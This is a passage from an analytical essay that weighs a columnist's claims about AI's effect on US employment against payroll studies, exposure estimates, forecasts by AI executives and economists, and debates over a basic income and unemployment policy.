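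Other researchers have questioned whether AI is the cause. Morgan Frank and colleagues found in 2026 that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT came out, which fits Edwards's dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see this early decline but attribute it to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022, exposed occupations were back at about their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that much of the link between exposure and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with payroll data and still found the link.

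Evidence from other countries is mixed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Edwards would expect if the whole market were weak. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The French result is much closer to the Stanford result than to a finding of no effect.

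On balance, Edwards's "almost everything" is too strong for the United States. A weak market for graduates could account for perhaps half of the gap in the payroll data, but interest rates alone explain little of it. AI is a plausible cause of much of the rest, though none of these studies proves it. The upskilling explanation, unlike the AI one, implies that if unemployment keeps falling, employers should relax their requirements and the gap should narrow.

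### How many people work in exposed jobs

None of this amounts to mass unemployment, and Edwards argues that it couldn't, because exposed jobs "don't employ enough people". Her figure of 170 million workers matches the 170.3 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) counted for 2025, though that count includes a person with two jobs twice. How many of those jobs are exposed depends almost entirely on the cutoff used to define exposure.

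Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the scores that both the Stanford economists and Atkinson and Yamco use. They judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), they estimated that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, and about 80% could see at least a tenth affected. The table shows how many of the 170.3 million jobs these and other shares represent.

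| Jobs that count as exposed | Share of US jobs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 occupations on the Bureau of Labor Statistics list | 6% | 10 million |
| At least half of tasks affected (Eloundou and colleagues) | 19% | 32 million |
| The most exposed third of employment (Atkinson and Yamco) | 33% | 57 million |
| Exposed on the International Monetary Fund's estimate for advanced economies | 60% | 102 million |
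| At least a tenth of tasks affected (Eloundou and colleagues) | 80% | 136 million |

Some of these cutoffs are arbitrary. A group defined as the most exposed third would stay the same size even if AI became twice as capable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer classification, which sorts every occupation from low to very high exposure, is also only a ranking. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high rank doesn't mean employment will decline. It also notes that the theoretical scores assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so counts based on them, including the 19% and the 80%, probably understate what current models can do.

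About 7 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026. Raising the unemployment rate to 10%, roughly its peak after the 2008 crisis, would take about 10 million more. That would mean losing every job in the bureau's 18 occupations if only those were at risk, or fewer than one job in five if the most exposed third were at risk. Those jobs are not confined to "AI and tech", as Edwards put it. The most common are shop supervisor, secretary and customer service representative.

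By all but the narrowest definition, exposed jobs employ enough people that losing those jobs could cause very high unemployment. That is unlikely because exposure seldom leads to job loss and most people who lose a job find another. Edwards has good arguments for the second point, and she doesn't need the claim about how many people work in exposed jobs.

Counting lost jobs may also understate the damage. In her May column, Edwards described the jobs that AI threatens as good ones, and she told Newton that the outcome depends partly on whether people are still buying things. The average earnings she cites imply that the top tenth of workers receive about 38% of all pay, so layoffs among them would cut spending far out of proportion to the number of jobs lost. So far, though, the largest losses on the bureau's list have been in customer service, where few people earn close to $250,000.

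## How her view compares with forecasts by AI companies, consultancies and economists

Edwards and the people she criticizes disagree more about what would happen to displaced workers than about how many jobs AI might eliminate. The estimates she cites run up to 15 million jobs, enough to cause a severe recession if they were all lost at once. She expects nearly everyone affected to find other work, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks many might not.

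### The AI executives

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, reports that his emphasis has shifted several times since. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. In May 2026 he talked about productivity instead, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and get roughly ten times as much done. A month later he returned to the warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing, without a figure or date, that there is a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss whatever anyone does to prevent it.

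In November 2026, press reports said Anthropic's CEO had repeated his original forecast, but they differed on how strongly he put it. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, reported him saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is so close to his 2025 wording that it may be the same remark. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported him saying only that AI could replace some of those jobs in that time.

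Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, expects much less in the short run. He wrote in July that AI had had no significant effect on the US labor market and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg reported that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. McCrory's one-year forecast is therefore close to Edwards's.

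Sam Altman's view of the pace of job loss has also moved closer to hers. He warned in June 2025 that entry-level jobs were at serious risk, but in May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, Fortune reported. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* that he had expected far more jobs to disappear by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

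Olson pointed out in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* that Altman and Amodei both softened their forecasts while preparing to sell shares to the public. Edwards suspects that AI executives exaggerate job losses to make their products sound powerful, but they can also have a motive to play the losses down. That motive explains Altman's change of mind better than Amodei's, since Amodei renewed his warning within weeks of Anthropic's filing to go public.

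### Economists and banks

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of more than ten. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, projects that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise annual labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The McKinsey Global Institute published a comparable forecast that year, as did a group including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found young workers faring worse in exposed jobs.

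These are forecasts of output, so they don't include job losses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) links output to job losses with a model of the US economy up to 2030. Anthropic published the paper, and McCrory is one of its authors. In the model, AI takes over or speeds up part of the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. People who lose those jobs look for other work, such as construction, and unemployment rises while they search. Without AI, the model's unemployment rate would be 3.8% in 2030.

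The economists describe three scenarios and attach no probability to any of them. In the modest scenario, where AI's effect on output is slightly larger than Acemoglu's estimate, unemployment reaches 3.9%. In the substantial scenario, which corresponds to the Goldman and McKinsey forecasts, it reaches 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that knowledge workers did in 2025. Unemployment rises to 11.9% overall and 17.9% among knowledge workers, although the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI.

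The substantial scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* closely resembles what Edwards describes. In that scenario, 2.5% of all workers have been displaced from knowledge work by 2030, but 1.8% have already moved to another occupation and only 0.7% still need to. With 170 million workers, about four million people would be displaced, and about three million of them would be back in work.

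In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people, and displaced workers have a much harder time changing occupations than in the past. Between 1947 and 1987, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation, and over the next thirty years they appeared at about half its rate. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

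In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider four scenarios over 30 years. In the worst, unemployment gradually rises by two percentage points and the share of people in the labor force falls by four, leaving 6% fewer people in work. That is about 10 million out of 170 million workers, in the middle of Edwards's range, but in this scenario the losses are permanent. They don't assign the scenario a probability either.

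| | How many jobs | How soon | Which workers | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | No figure of her own; cites 5 to 15 million | Probably gradually | Mainly people in well-paid jobs | Very unlikely, except for a small share |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; 10–20% unemployment | One to five years from May 2025 | Entry-level office workers first | "Decent possibility" |
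| Altman | No current figure | More slowly than he expected | Entry-level office workers | Only if people can't find new kinds of work |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 11.9% unemployment | By 2030 | Knowledge workers | No, but finding new work is slow |
| Dynan and colleagues, worst scenario | 6% fewer people in work | Over 30 years | Not specified | Yes |

### What 15 million lost jobs would do to unemployment

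Edwards's own figures show how much the unemployment rate would depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs. With 7.5 million people unemployed in a labor force of 170 million, the rate is 4.4%. If AI eliminated five million jobs at once, and nobody had yet found other work or stopped looking, the rate would rise to 7.4%. If it eliminated 15 million, the rate would be 13.2%.

If the 15 million displacements were spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 million people a year would lose their jobs on top of ordinary layoffs. If each person found a job after three months, about 375,000 of them would be out of work at any one time, adding 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If each search took a year, 1.5 million would be out of work and the rate would rise by 0.9 points. In a survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median American expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight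 months to find a job in a new occupation. Searches of that length would add 0.6 points. These estimates assume that the labor force stays the same size, everyone finds work eventually, and displaced workers don't take jobs that other unemployed people would have gotten.

But a slow pace of job loss is reassuring only if displaced workers are getting hired again. If none of the 15 million found work and all of them kept looking, unemployment would reach 13.2% after ten years, the same rate as if all the jobs had disappeared at once.

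The top of Amodei's 2025 range, 20% unemployment, is worse than anything Edwards considers. It would put 34 million people out of work, 26.5 million more than now. That increase exceeds the job losses of 2020, which she thought were larger than any estimate for AI. She may have left out his forecast because he gave an unemployment rate rather than a number of jobs.

### Whether AI could create an idle class

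The phrase "idle class" comes from *Technology and wealth inequality*, a blog post that Altman wrote in January 2014, before OpenAI existed. He predicted an idle class only "if we cannot find a new kind of work for billions of people". He thought better education was probably the best solution, and noted that people who lost jobs to the steam engine and the factory had found other things to do.

In her May column, Edwards quoted Altman's statement that the government "will just have to give these people money", but left out the condition he attached to it. She presented the statement as a prediction that AI will make millions of people unemployable. She also told Platformer that Altman had called giving people money the only thing government could do, though his post discusses education at length. Her criticism fits Amodei's recent writing better than it fits Altman's post.

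Edwards's main objection, that smaller staffs don't imply permanent unemployment, rests on history. Shoe factories employed far more people in 1905 than in 2005, and the country didn't end up with a class of permanently unemployed shoemakers. Her logic is right, because if a firm cuts staff and its prices fall, its customers have money left to spend on other things, and providing those things takes work. People have usually done that work, but the argument doesn't prove they always will.

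She also objects to letting former employers decide who can work again. On Pitchfork Economics, she asked why government should give up on 20 million people because the companies that laid them off no longer need them. A company knows whether it needs its own copywriters but has no special insight into whether other employers do. This is a good reason to ignore sweeping claims in a layoff announcement, but it doesn't answer Amodei's argument, which is about what AI will be able to do for every employer.

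Her charge of classism raises a fair question about priorities, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. It also fits Altman's post poorly, since much of the post is about people on the minimum wage and the decline of Detroit.

The strongest reply to Edwards is that AI could also do the jobs people would move into. Tractors couldn't do factory work, and factory machines couldn't do office work, so people whose jobs disappeared, or at least their children, could find other work. Amodei argues that AI is a more general substitute for human thinking. According to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha's summary of Amodei's January essay, the new jobs that would normally appear are cognitive work that AI is also good at. If law firms started hiring people to check contracts written by AI, for example, another AI might soon do the checking. Manual work might not be safe for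 long either. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek lists self-replicating robots that devalue physical labor among the later signs of an AI take-off.

Economists often answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, companies might reserve scarce computing power for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have some work at some wage. If computing gets cheap enough, no employer will pay a person more than the AI would cost, and that wage might be too low to live on. Amodei thinks AI could also advance too quickly for this adjustment to happen.

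Edwards doesn't really answer what would happen if AI left people with no other work to do. She told Platformer that every technology is different, that a permanent idle class would be unprecedented, and that AI has had few tangible effects on the economy so far. These are good reasons to think this isn't happening now. McCrory adds another, that the Labor Department's database contains no occupation for which Claude handles every task. But past technologies all left people other work to do, so their history can't settle the question.

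A better answer would start from the jobs she wants to help people into, such as nursing and teaching. Dynan and colleagues expect people to go on wanting human care even as machines provide more of it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay outside knowledge work ends up a third higher than it would have been without AI, because workers there become relatively scarce. Displaced people gradually move into those jobs. But the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Edwards said a lot would have to go wrong for a permanent idle class to emerge. Roughly, AI would have to do most new office work, robots would have to do most manual work, and customers would have to stop caring whether a person looks after them.

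### Universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Edwards traces the idea to both civil rights leaders and the technology industry. She admires the version she associates with Martin Luther King Jr., Bayard Rustin and A. Philip Randolph, who wanted a guaranteed income to give workers more power over their employers, but she rejects the industry's version, which she sees as a way to placate people with money after giving up on them.

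Her economic objection is that cash doesn't fix broken markets. Childcare costs about $24,000 a year, she says, so a $20,000 payment wouldn't cover it, let alone health insurance. The payment also wouldn't fix the shortage of childcare places. She would rather spend the money on public services and give workers more power through unions. To deal with concentrated wealth, she favors breaking up monopolies and raising corporate and estate taxes.

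The cost supports her view. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest. Replacing existing benefits would save money but also shift support from poor households toward middle-income ones.

Edwards's account of AI executives' views is partly out of date. In April 2026, a month before her column, Altman said he believed in a basic income less than he once did, because a fixed payment wouldn't meet society's real needs, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. OpenAI suggested public wealth funds and shorter workweeks in a policy paper that month, Fortune reported. Amodei does propose a basic income, but only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He suggests funding it with taxes on the relevant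 companies or on capital gains, which is hard to reconcile with Edwards's complaint that AI executives only want solutions that preserve their wealth.

Ioana Marinescu, a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a response that accommodates much of what Edwards wants. She would help people who lose their jobs find new ones, and would address the shift of income away from workers with a basic income funded by a tax on the digital economy. Korinek and Lee Lockwood would fund a basic income through consumption taxes, because they expect almost all income to eventually go to the owners of capital.

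If Edwards is right that most displaced workers will find jobs, a universal payment is a wasteful way to help them, since most of the money would go to people who hadn't lost anything. But much of her alternative would fail to help displaced workers if she is wrong, because higher minimum wages, paid leave and unions help only people who have a job. Free childcare and Medicaid would still be useful to someone who will never work again, but they wouldn't replace lost wages.

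### Whether policy needs a number

Edwards is right that nobody should need to know whether AI will eliminate 7 million or 7.5 million jobs before acting. But the estimates she cites differ by a factor of three, and losing 15 million jobs could raise the unemployment rate by anywhere from 0.2 to almost 9 percentage points.

Her claim holds for starting reform. Anthropic's policy announcement *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay, lists modernizing unemployment insurance among the measures worth taking whatever happens. But the company ties most of its other proposals to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, it proposes training grants and wage insurance, which replaces some of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance and helping people with basic needs. It would consider a basic income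 only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

The number of people out of work at once also affects how much funding is needed. If each unemployed worker got $500 a week, supporting the 375,000 people in the mildest version of the ten-year example would cost about $10 billion a year. The annual cost would be $39 billion if each job search took a year, and $390 billion if all 15 million were out of work at once. The payroll tax Edwards proposes would raise less money as these costs rose, because fewer people would be on payrolls.

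The right policy could depend on whether the job losses are permanent. Dynan and colleagues suggest that if jobs were permanently scarce, the government might lower the age for full Social Security benefits and encourage shorter workweeks, so that more people could have a job. But if displaced workers only needed time to find new work, early retirement would remove people employers still wanted and make Social Security's finances worse. The pace of job losses matters too. When demand for a skill falls slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other careers, so fewer people need help.

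A program that expands automatically would avoid some of this guesswork. Marinescu has designed a safety net that adapts as disruption accelerates, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. In the same collection, Korinek and Lockwood argue that the government should preserve its capacity to tax and borrow in case it has to support many more people. Spending on Edwards's proposed benefits would also grow with the number of claimants. She has said the benefits could last longer in a weak labor market, but she hasn't said how weak it would have to be. For revenue, she would start with the $2.3 trillion a year that she says the government gives up through tax breaks, though she also wants to spend that money on childcare and Medicaid.
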